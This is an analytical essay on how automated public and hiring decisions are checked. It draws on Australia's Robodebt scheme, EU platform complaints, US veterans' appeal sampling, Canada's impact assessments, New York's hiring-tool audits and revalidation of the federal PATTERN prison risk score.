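A leading objection to giving up case-by-case review is that appeals help reveal faults in the system. If more refused claimants in Marta's city appealed, the city would have more chances to find out what is wrong with its software. Designers test for the problems they think of, but appeals can reveal problems they missed, such as a claimant's frozen bank account. Appeals exposed a misreading of the travel-expenses rule in the Dutch student grant software. But Marta's appeals officer restored her money without changing the 14-day rule, so the city learned nothing from her case.

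### Averaging a year's pay

Australian officials learned of a fault in an automated process through hundreds of appeals but kept using it. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used the process, which became known as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid social security. Benefits there depend on fortnightly earnings, which recipients report themselves. The judge Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the software spread the income employers had reported to the tax office evenly over the period it covered, then compared the result with what the person had declared.

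Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the software averages this to A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. She appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits, although she declared everything correctly.

The department asked people to explain such discrepancies. If someone didn't reply, or gave an explanation the department considered unsatisfactory, it assumed an overpayment and added a 10 percent "recovery fee". It then deducted the money from benefits, took it from tax refunds or sent debt collectors. Under the previous system, compliance officers had reviewed the most suspicious files by hand and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Robodebt mostly dropped that step and made a debt the default for anyone who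 didn't reply.

By the time Robodebt stopped, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### Why 431 rulings did not stop Robodebt

People could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department, to review a debt. Between 2016 and 2022, members of its first tier questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114, Kyrou reports. On March 8, 2017, one member, Professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging was unlawful because averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. Carney had invited the department to the hearing and ordered it to answer specific legal questions. The department did not attend, and its written submissions left two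 of the questions unanswered. Carney told it to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the legal power to obtain.

Appeals therefore exposed the fault. A single file was enough, because the software applied the same mistaken calculation to everyone, and anyone who compared a casual worker's payslips with the average could see the mistake. But the scheme ran for more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports 220,439 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 under the versions that began in early 2017 or later.

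The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated why nothing changed after the rulings. A summary of its report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes how the department that ran the scheme kept the rulings from having any wider effect.

The tribunal heard first-tier cases in private and didn't publish the decisions, so the next person with a Robodebt couldn't cite Carney's ruling, and other tribunal members might not know of it. The department knew about the ruling, and as a government litigant it had a duty to help the tribunal reach the right decision. The inquiry found that the department breached this duty by not telling tribunal members about the earlier rulings.

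An appeal by the department would probably have made the issue public, since the tribunal usually published second-tier decisions. But the department's lawyers concluded that the rulings contained no legal error. In May 2018, a recommendation against challenging one ruling warned that doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and could undermine the whole approach. The inquiry doubted that the department had refrained from appealing out of concern for the recipients, and said that even if it had, it should have weighed that concern against the question of whether a government programme was legal.

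The inquiry also found that the department had no system for reviewing the rulings together or for raising important ones with senior officials. Its chief lawyer accepted that she had failed in her responsibility to make sure someone monitored the legal issues they raised. The manager in charge of appeals had never read Carney's decision, and said that staff could not read all of the 13,000 rulings that arrived each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). In March 2018 the department's new head asked its chief lawyer about the decision: "Did we make an error?" The lawyer replied that it had not, because it had relied on the information it had at the time. That might excuse an official's handling of a single file, but the ruling was about the department's method.

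The department's defence, that it could choose which tribunal members to follow because they disagreed, is weak. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the rulings ran almost four to one against averaging, and that the inquiry found the 114 in favour of it had not considered the relevant law. A department that honestly thought the law was unclear could have asked a court to settle it.

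Robodebt supports only part of the objection, however. Tribunal members found the fault without any technical knowledge of the system, but it had already been foreseen. In December 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. A better filing system would have done little about officials who were unwilling to accept this.

It took court cases to end Robodebt. The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, the month a class action began, and formally ended the scheme in June 2020. It settled the class action for A$112 million in 2021, on top of refunds. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the court replaced that settlement in June 2026 with one providing A$475 million in compensation. The total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions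 as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

### Giving a tribunal the duty to generalise

In October 2024 Australia replaced the tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal, and legislators wrote several of the lessons into its statute. The new tribunal's president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that show up in its cases, and can send an important case to a senior panel, whose decision most other members must then consider in similar cases. The tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law or have significant policy implications, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. The law also revived the Administrative Review Council, which oversaw the whole system for reviewing government decisions until it lost its funding in 2015, just as Robodebt began.

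Kyrou, who was the old tribunal's president, is confident that these measures together would prevent another Robodebt. He thinks the new tribunal would have acted by March 2017 at the latest. He has a stake in the reform, however, and concedes that the department could have avoided a decision by the panel. An agency can do this by dropping each awkward debt before the hearing, which the claimant has every reason to accept.

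A tribunal also cannot make an agency learn from its rulings. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined how four federal agencies used tribunal decisions. Most had no agency-wide way of learning from them. Some left them to in-house lawyers, and the agencies made particularly little use of cases that settled. Also in 2024, the tribunal cast doubt on income apportionment, another method of assigning earnings to fortnights. That October, the Department of Social Services announced that it would continue reviewing debts according to its own reading of the law. An agency may be right to disagree with a tribunal, but it then needs to get an answer from a court, which the government failed to do over averaging.

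### Pooling complaints

An office that receives thousands of complaints can see patterns that a tribunal member with one file can't. Australia also had such an office, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies. It opened an inquiry into Robodebt in early 2017 and knew that year that the scheme affected tens of thousands of people.

According to the official summary, social services officials at first withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman. They later sent it with newer, contradictory advice and a false assurance that the department running the scheme had changed the process to deal with the problem. The Ombudsman relied heavily on the assurance that Robodebt was lawful, and ministers and officials then quoted the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. The Ombudsman apparently didn't know about the tribunal's rulings, so nobody connected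 the tribunal's legal answer with the Ombudsman's understanding of the scale of the problem.

The EU's Digital Services Act subjects the largest online platforms to both individual complaints and system-level oversight. Under Article 20, online platforms must let users complain about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to an independent body, although its decision does not bind the platform. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to society, including risks to elections and public health. Independent auditors check their compliance every year under Article 37.

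Eder (2024), in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, welcomes the stronger right to complain, which covers hidden measures such as demotion, where a platform shows a post to fewer people without removing it. But he argues that better procedures can't remove the limits of complaints. Users can't appeal against the design of a recommendation system. Much of the harm, such as damage to public debate, doesn't violate any one person's rights, and it also affects people who don't use the platform. Human reviewers can't keep up with automated decisions, and relying on complaints makes individuals responsible for policing large companies. Eder sees these limits as the reason to have risk assessments, and he wants civil society groups to help refine the assessment standards each time platforms repeat the process.

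Appeals could still provide evidence for the assessments. Suppose users who write in Maltese win their appeals three times as often as users who write in German. No single successful appeal would show that the software handles Maltese badly, but the comparison would give the platform a good reason to test it. The platform could then require more confidence before its software removes Maltese posts, as Meta did for posts in general in 2025. Eder notes that the act only outlines how platforms should carry out the assessments, so much depends on whether the Commission and the auditors ask for this kind of analysis.

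The comparison between languages might mislead, because Maltese users may appeal only when they are sure of winning, while German users appeal against everything. Any reversal rate depends on which decisions users choose to dispute. If a platform removes a million posts, users dispute 1,000 of the removals and an independent body reverses 500, the public knows that the platform made at least 500 mistakes, but not how many of the 999,000 undisputed removals were wrong. The reversal rate is 50 percent, but the overall error rate could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 100 percent.

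People who appeal are unlikely to be typical of everyone affected. A shop that sells through its account has more reason to appeal than someone who lost a holiday photo, and a user who doesn't understand the platform's notice may not realise that an appeal is possible. To account for this, platforms could have staff review a random sample of undisputed removals, by language and type of content, and compare the results with the appeals.

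### Sampling veterans' cases

Random sampling doesn't depend on who complains, which is partly why Mashaw and the Administrative Conference recommended this kind of quality control in the 1970s. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides veterans' appeals over disability compensation and other benefits, has provided an unusually good test of it. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft opinions for quality review. Staff attorneys read the drafts and wrote to the judge when they found a legal error, so the judge could correct it before the Board issued the decision.

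Cases were selected for review at random, so the reviewed cases should have resembled the others in every other respect. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) compared the two groups using records on nearly 600,000 cases. If the attorneys were catching errors that mattered, veterans should have appealed reviewed decisions less often, and courts should have overturned fewer of them. Ho and colleagues found that review had no appreciable effect on either.

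The researchers trace this to the programme's design. The Board used the reviews both to correct errors and to report its accuracy, so every error the attorneys recorded would lower the reported accuracy. In 2018 the Board reported that 94 percent of its decisions were accurate, after increasing its output by 62 percent in a year, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an opinion piece from a Stanford research institute. At that rate, the attorneys would object to about six of every 100 drafts, and the other 94 would go out unchanged, including any with mistakes that the Board's definition of an error left out. One of the researchers, David Ames, called the accuracy rate "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems", according to Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* (2019). He thought the Board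 should have had the same attorneys work directly on reducing errors.

The experiment is strong evidence that this review didn't improve the cases it covered, but weaker evidence on whether judges learned from it. A judge who learned from one memo would write better opinions in unreviewed cases too, and a comparison between the two groups would miss that. But the Board does not seem to have been looking for general lessons. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, later found that the Board still checked a random sample of drafts each month but had not fully assessed the causes of common errors. Without knowing why judges kept making a mistake, the Board could only correct it one draft at a time.

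The problem may not be unique to the Board. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article, looks at quality programmes in three federal agencies that decide huge numbers of cases. It describes years of halting efforts to balance speed against quality, and finds that the agencies were unclear about what the programmes were for. Still, one programme that combined correcting errors with advertising accuracy is not much of a reason to give up sampling. An agency could have outsiders define and count the errors, so that its own staff lose nothing by finding them.

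### The cases nobody brings

Whether appeals or samples are more useful depends partly on the fault. Suppose that a programming mistake in Marta's city affects one claim in 2,000, or 50 of its 100,000 claims a year. A random sample of 1,000 claims would have about a 60 percent chance of missing them all. If one in ten of the people affected appeals, the city gets five appeals with the same odd feature, and an officer who sees them together might recognise the pattern. Appeals are therefore a good way to find rare faults that are obvious once someone opens the file.

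A bad cutoff, by contrast, is easier to detect in a random sample than in appeals. With the strict cutoff and weak reviewers in the earlier example, the city refused 6,000 valid claims. A random sample of 1,000 claims would reveal about 60 of those if the city investigated each one fully. But each appeal would look unremarkable, because it would concern one person with a high score and a valid claim, which can happen under any sensible cutoff. Douek's point about content moderation applies here, since the harm comes from a choice that somebody made before any of the cases existed.

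In either case, someone has to be responsible for comparing the files and able to change the setting or make whoever controls it respond. Marta's appeals officer could record why she reversed each refusal, choosing from a short list of reasons such as "late document, good excuse". If that reason accounted for a third of all reversals, the benefits department would have to explain why it kept the 14-day rule. The officer should also include refusals that the city dropped before a decision on the appeal. Publishing the figures would make them harder for the department to ignore.

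Even a perfect record of appeals would leave out most of the people affected. If each of Australia's 545 rulings on averaging (431 adverse and 114 favourable) concerned a different person, they covered about one in 800 of the people against whom the government raised unlawful debts. Others may have succeeded earlier, through the department's internal reviews. The tribunal charged nothing for social security cases, so cost alone doesn't explain the low number. The Ombudsman points out that people may lack the resources, capacity or knowledge to pursue a review. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia judge likewise described many recipients as vulnerable and "ill-equipped" to understand or challenge the debts. Robodebt treated people who did not answer its first letter as debtors, and people who struggle to answer a letter are also unlikely to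 lodge an appeal.

Sampling can leave the same gap. The veterans' Board drew its sample from cases that veterans had already appealed, so its attorneys never saw the file of a veteran who was wrongly refused at the first stage and did not appeal. To find such cases, an agency has to sample its original decisions.

The city also has to sample the claims it never questioned. Marta's neighbour, who hid some income and scored 0.41, has no reason to complain about being paid, and no investigator will open the file. Appeals therefore reveal wrong refusals but not wrong payments. If the city adjusted its cutoff using appeals alone, it would only find reasons to raise it. If it retrained its model only on files its investigators had opened, the training data would leave out people like the neighbour, and the model would go on giving them low scores. Fully investigating a few hundred randomly chosen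 unflagged claims would show how common wrong payments are, but would also trouble many honest claimants.

Even that sample would miss some people. Someone who gave up halfway through the online form has no claim, no score and no decision to appeal. To find out how many there are, the city would have to look beyond its own files, for instance by asking people at food banks whether they had tried to apply.

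## Whether assessments, audits and revalidation constrain anyone

Green would presume that human review doesn't work until an agency proves that it does. Impact assessments, audits and revalidation should have to pass the same test, since an auditor whose report changes nothing protects Marta no better than an investigator who signs everything. An agency should have to show that these tools find real faults and that somebody then fixes them. Canada, New York City and the US federal prison system have each used one of the tools for several years, long enough to check whether that happens.

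### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019 (Kaye 2024, *AI Governance on the Ground*). It covers federal systems that make or support administrative decisions (the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*), so it still applies when an official makes the final decision. The directive requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it puts a system into use. The department must also update the assessment on a schedule, and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

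The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the assessment as a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Officials report, for example, whether the system affects access to services, whether it uses sensitive personal data and whether people can seek recourse. The answers earn points, and the total puts the system on one of four impact levels. Higher levels require more safeguards. Because the department scores its own system and a higher level means more work, it has a reason to choose the milder answer when two are defensible.

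Canada's immigration department went through this process for the software that triages visitor visa applications from abroad. *Is This Not Enough?* compares the published assessment and peer review with what applicants wrote about the system on Reddit. The software sorts applications by complexity and, for some simple ones, decides that the applicant is eligible. It never refuses anyone. An officer still checks whether anything else bars the person from entering and makes the final decision. The officer doesn't see the sorting rules or the software's analysis. DWP takes a similar precaution with its benefit advances.

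The department's answers put the software at level 2, "moderate" impact. That level requires a peer review, consultation records, quarterly reviews, basic bias testing, a way for people to override the system, and recourse. The department chose "little to no impact" for the effect on individuals' rights and freedoms, partly because the software only sorts applications and approves some of them.

"Little to no impact" is a fair description of the decisions the software makes itself, but sorting also affects how long people wait. Simple applications move faster, while applicants with complicated ones get little relief. People on Reddit were planning weddings, jobs and births around the wait. One wrote that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390. Another, pregnant and due in November, wanted her parents with her and didn't know whether to apply again after a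 refusal. The posts can't show how much of any delay the software caused, but they suggest that "little to no impact" overlooks how much the wait matters to applicants.

The form also limits what outsiders can learn from it. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a written explanation, and most of the others offer fixed answers. The department reported that it had tested for bias, analysed effects by gender, checked its data, and kept logs of changes and overrides. But it repeatedly noted that many of the related documents were not public, so a reader can learn that a bias test took place but not its results.

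The peer review was more thorough. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows reviewers from government, universities, civil society groups and outside companies. The immigration department's reviewer was the National Research Council, another federal body. The council's report explains that the software uses a decision tree, a chain of simple questions learned from past applications. The council called the approach "excellent, simple and clear", endorsed retraining every three months, and recommended trying more complex models. The department kept the decision tree because the alternatives would have been harder to explain.

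That exchange is the most useful part of the record, because an expert made a specific technical suggestion and the department had to give a reason for rejecting it. But the reviewer mainly examined the modelling, and neither document shows that anyone changed the sorting because of the assessment. The clearest effect was on procedure, since level 2 required the department to do the reviews, testing and record-keeping.

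Applicants could not learn from either document which facts the software uses, how it defines a complex application, or how its sorting affects the wait. The assessment mentions bias testing for gender but says little about nationality or money, which applicants wondered about most. One Reddit user described a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and reported having C$1,500. An officer refused the application because the friend's finances were insufficient. The user asked, "Is this not enough?", and others on these forums guessed about bank balances and proof of property.

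This evidence is limited because only about 5 percent of the 3,227 posts fell into groups that concerned visitor visas, and people who post about visas are probably more worried than most applicants. The officer, not the software, refused the transit visa, so even a perfect assessment of the software would not have explained the refusal. Publishing the exact sorting rules would help people tailor their applications to them, though *Is This Not Enough?* points out that guesswork on forums may encourage the same thing.

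The Treasury Board secretariat has kept revising the directive and the questionnaire. Its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the directive's scope, periodic review, peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges. The secretariat planned to publish the resulting changes in late spring 2025, according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page.

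### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 relies less on the organisation's own account. Since July 5, 2023, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose among candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*).

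The auditor has to calculate an *impact ratio* for each group, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits*. This is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations, such as Black women. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

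Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 can keep using it if the employer posts the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply. Publishing the figure is meant to lead candidates to avoid unfair employers and to push companies toward fairer tools.

Some tools only score candidates and leave the choice to the employer. For these, the auditor reports the share of each group scoring above the median, whatever cutoff the employer uses. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the auditor reports a ratio of 1 between the two groups' rates. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 15 of them are men, the interview rates are 15 percent for men and 5 percent for women, a ratio of 0.33 that the audit doesn't show.

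Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 of them in 44 reports. Employers may rely on data that an auditor has pooled from many companies, so readers often couldn't tell whether a posted audit included any of the employer's own applicants. If there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data, and in at least one audit the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, so the results couldn't reveal anything about the tool.

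In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If s is the number of people from a group whom the tool selected, n the number who applied, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

In the example, if another 50 applicants did not give their sex, the women's rate could be between 40/150 and 90/150. With the men's rate at 0.5, the ratio could be between 0.53 and 1.2. By this method, 70 percent of the ratios in the posted audits could really have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because it assumes that everyone with missing data belongs to the same group. If the missing applicants had the same mix as the others, the figure would be 28 percent.

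Even so, 53 percent of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. The audits made these low ratios public, but the law did not require the employers to act on them.

### Employers who decide whether the law covers them

Few employers posted audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker might, about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 reports and 13 notices.

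These counts don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. The city's rules limit this to employers who rely on the score alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, so two companies could use the same software and only one would have to audit it. Each company decides for itself whether the law covers its use, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, may never have heard of the law, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a researcher can count employers who comply but can't identify those who don't.

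The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers can properly treat themselves as exempt from the law if human managers play the predominant role. An employer can therefore use case-by-case review to avoid system-level oversight. If a manager gives the tool's score slightly less weight than the interview, the law doesn't cover the tool, even if the tool chose who got interviews. State legislators have proposed bills to close this gap.

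The law's penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues calculate a maximum of $547,500 a year, though it is unclear whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. An employer who posts a poor ratio may face a discrimination suit that costs far more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suit would cost $2 million and that posting the audit makes a suit 10 percentage points more likely. Posting then has an expected cost of $200,000, so not posting is cheaper unless the chance of the maximum fine is above about 37 percent.

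New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the city's AI hiring law, but job seekers usually don't know which software ranked them. The state comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Department staff found one problem when they checked 32 companies' posted audits, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

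If the comptroller was right about all 17, the department caught at most about 6 percent of them, a lower rate than most of the human reviewers in the experiments achieved. The department's staff were reading published documents, without a time limit like the one Marta's investigator had. According to the comptroller, they had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

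The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It also has a new commissioner, more money and a new analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. If companies follow that advice, the threat of enforcement will have led them to list their tools, which the duty to publish did not. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote.

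Oversight of city agencies' own software has a similar weakness. The comptroller reported in August 2026 that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023, and that some city policies still depended on voluntary risk assessments and on agencies reporting their own tools (City & State (2026)). The council has ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees (New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026)).

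### Testing a prison risk score again

A score can become wrong without anyone changing the software. Suppose 63 in every 100 claims with Marta's score of 0.63 were invalid when the builders made the model. Then a factory closes and thousands of honest people apply, so only 40 in 100 such claims are invalid. The software still gives them 0.63, and the city's cutoff of 0.60 still flags them. This growing gap between what a score predicts and what happens is called *calibration drift*. The cutoff of 0.60 implies that a wrong refusal is one and a half times as bad as a wrong payment, but when the true probability is 0.40, refusing the claim makes sense only if a wrong payment is at least one and a half times as bad as a wrong refusal.

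The US Congress included a safeguard against this in the First Step Act of 2018, which requires the Justice Department to review, validate and publish its prison risk tool every year. The tool, PATTERN, adds up points for age, criminal history, behaviour in prison, completed courses and other facts. It has separate versions for men and women, and for any rearrest and rearrest for violence. *Cut points* on each scale divide prisoners into minimum, low, medium and high risk.

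The risk categories affect how soon people go home. A prisoner who takes part in approved programmes, and whose offence doesn't disqualify them, earns 10 days of credit for every 30 days. Someone who stays at minimum or low risk earns 15, or about 60 more days over a year of programmes.

The fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), followed 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. The institute is the Justice Department's research agency, and it hired two outside academics to do the work. For men on the general scale, the results were:

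| Risk category | Score | Share of men at last assessment | Rearrested or returned to custody within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −22 to 5 | 10.2% | 9.6% |
| Low | 6 to 39 | 41.8% | 31.4% |
| Medium | 40 to 54 | 24.4% | 58.9% |
| High | 55 to 109 | 23.6% | 77.5% |

The reviewers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who wasn't. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. PATTERN's AUC was 0.775 for these men, which the review counts as strong. But the AUC measures only how well the scores rank people, so it can stay about the same while the rearrest rate at each score rises or falls. The last column of the table is therefore better for detecting drift. Scores and rearrest rates were similar to those of earlier groups, which suggests there was little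 drift.

The average hides many mistakes about individuals. Of the men whom the general scale rated medium or high risk, 32 percent were not rearrested within three years. On the violence scale the figure was 68 percent, partly because violent rearrest is less common.

### What the prison reviews changed

The Bureau of Prisons began scoring everyone in its custody with version 1.2 of PATTERN after the Justice Department released it in January 2020. The first review, the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, came out in January 2021. The consultants had obtained the tool's data and code, and they reported serious errors in how its developers had defined, coded and scored some of the items. The bureau corrected the typing errors on its forms, but the department put off recalculating the points until it had consulted an independent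 committee and the attorney general had approved a plan. The department published a rebuilt version, 1.3, in December 2021 and adopted it in April 2022. The bureau therefore scored prisoners for about 15 months with points that the department knew came from faulty data.

In April 2022 the attorney general also changed the cut points on the general scales. *PATTERN 1.3 Score Sheets*, from the defence lawyers' association NACDL, gives May 7, 2022 as the date for the new ones. Changing a cut point reclassifies people whose scores haven't changed. If the line between low and medium had moved from 36 to 40, every man with 36 to 39 points would have gone from medium to low without completing any courses. Such a move can also narrow a racial gap if one group has more people just above the old line. The department reported that its change reduced the tool's racial impact.

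Changing the cut point on the general scale can help only some prisoners, because a prisoner has to be in the lower group on both scales to earn the additional credits. In the fourth review, 2,445 men and 625 women were in the higher group solely because of the general scale. Another 14,421 men were in the higher group on both scales and would have gained nothing from a change to the general scale alone. *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (2025), a case in a federal district court in Virginia, involves one such man. His general score fell from 68 to 55 between April 2022 and April 2023, leaving him one point above the medium category, but his violence score of 40 was well inside the high range. He had worked out that even if he took every available course he could get no lower than medium, and so could not use his credits to shorten his sentence.

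Other faults have remained through several reviews. Black, Hispanic and Asian people were less likely to be rearrested than white people with the same general score, so the tool overpredicts their risk relative to white people's. The consultants reported this in 2021, found the same thing in the data behind the older version, and reported it again in 2024. New cut points can't remove this fault, because the same score corresponds to different rearrest rates in different groups. In September 2023 the bureau announced work with the University of California, Berkeley, on measuring reconviction instead of rearrest, which might reduce the problem, but the review gave no date for it. Two successive reviews also noted that the bureau counts prisoners on a waiting list for high-school classes as enrolled, though the tool's developers did not.

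Reviews of this kind also arrive late. The fourth came out in August 2024 but covered people released by September 2019, because the consultants needed three years of follow-up. It would not have shown any drift in the score that began in 2023. It is also the newest review on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' undated list of reports, although the statute requires one every year.

The reviewers' independence is also limited. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) describe *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* as PATTERN's first external validation, but Labrecque and Hester are the department's consultants. Although they were plainly willing to report errors, the department chose them and supplied their data.

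PATTERN is still the best of the three examples, because people with access to the records looked for mistakes, found them, and got the tool rebuilt.

### Rituals and symbols

Scholars had doubts about this kind of oversight long before algorithm audits existed. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. The quality of teaching or medical care is hard to judge, so auditors tend to check whether an organisation has a system for controlling it. Power thought this could fail in opposite ways. Staff may produce the paperwork and carry on as before, or they may organise their work around what the auditor can check and do it worse as a result.

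In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman describes how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without saying exactly what employers had to do to comply. Employers created anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures. Some of these measures helped workers and others were largely symbolic. Over time, judges came to accept their existence as evidence of fair treatment, often without examining whether they worked, so employers in effect helped define the law that was supposed to restrain them.

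Canada's immigration department could report that it had tested for bias without showing the results. In New York, one vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though demographic data was missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

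Edelman's final step hasn't clearly happened with hiring audits. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no federal body had promised to protect employers who publish audits, and employers feared that a posted ratio would be used against them. That fear kept audits off websites, but it also means a published ratio is more than a symbol, because a plaintiff's lawyer can use it. If courts or legislators protected anyone with a current audit, more employers would publish one, but Edelman's problem would become more serious.

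The PATTERN case counts against a sweeping version of Power's argument. The consultants tested whether the score predicted rearrest, as it is meant to, and not only whether the bureau had a validation procedure. They could do this because rearrest is fairly easy to count. A visa office has no equally simple record of which refused visitors would have gone home on time.

### Access, penalties and a duty to stop

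People who want to keep and strengthen these tools usually ask for outsiders to see the data. The prison reviews are good evidence for this, because the consultants found the errors by going through the original data and code. In New York, by contrast, employers typically lease their software, and neither they nor their auditors normally see the vendor's training data. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send each audit to the regulator, which would keep them all in a public archive. At present an employer can replace last year's audit with a new one at the same web address, and some have.

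Access helps only if somebody uses it. The city's enforcement department had access to 32 audits but missed nearly everything the comptroller noticed. The veterans' Board had random samples and trained attorneys but did not improve its decisions.

Penalties would influence an employer's decision to stay silent if it expects to be caught. In the invented example, even if the maximum fine were doubled, silence would be cheaper unless the chance of paying the fine was above about 18 percent. Finding more violators may be easier than raising the fine. The city could require every large employer to state each year which hiring tools it uses and why it considers any of them exempt. Investigators can't prove a violation from a missing web page, but they could prove that a statement was false, which would itself be a violation.

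The remaining proposal is a duty to stop using a system. Local Law 144 already imposes one, but it applies when the audit is missing, not when the result is bad. A stricter law could require an employer to suspend a tool, or justify it to the regulator, if the impact ratio at the cutoff the employer actually uses fell below 0.8. In Canada, a high score on the questionnaire now brings more safeguards, but some answers could instead rule a system out.

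A rule like that would make the measurement matter more. Gerchick and colleagues mention the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or model that gives the most presentable result. Results for small groups are also noisy. If a tool selects 5 of 10 Native American applicants, one more or one fewer selection changes the rate by 10 percentage points, so the tool could fail one year and pass the next by luck. Local Law 144 lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, which avoids the noise but means the audit doesn't check how the tool treats them.

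Stopping can also do harm if the tool's replacement is worse. Congress requires the Justice Department to have a risk system, so if the department withdrew PATTERN because it overpredicts risk for Black prisoners, it would have to classify prisoners some other way. Staff judgment might overpredict their risk by more, and nobody would be publishing the figures. A duty to stop works better when an agency is testing a system it doesn't yet depend on, as Amsterdam was when it abandoned its welfare model after a pilot.

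### Faults that each kind of check misses

A prison case manager who reviews one man's PATTERN form can see that it gives the wrong age or leaves out a course he finished. But the case manager could check a thousand forms without discovering that the points for criminal history were wrong, since every form would add up correctly. The consultants could detect that kind of error, but they took the bureau's records as they found them, and a mistaken disciplinary report in one man's file would have had no visible effect on a result based on 40,000 people. They could report that about a third of the men rated medium or high on the general scale would stay out of trouble, but not which ones, though a case manager who knew a prisoner well might have some idea whether he was one of them.

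Some errors escape both. Counting people on a waiting list as enrolled probably lowers their scores, and if it does, none of them has any reason to complain. The consultants noticed the practice only because they compared the bureau's definitions with the developers'.

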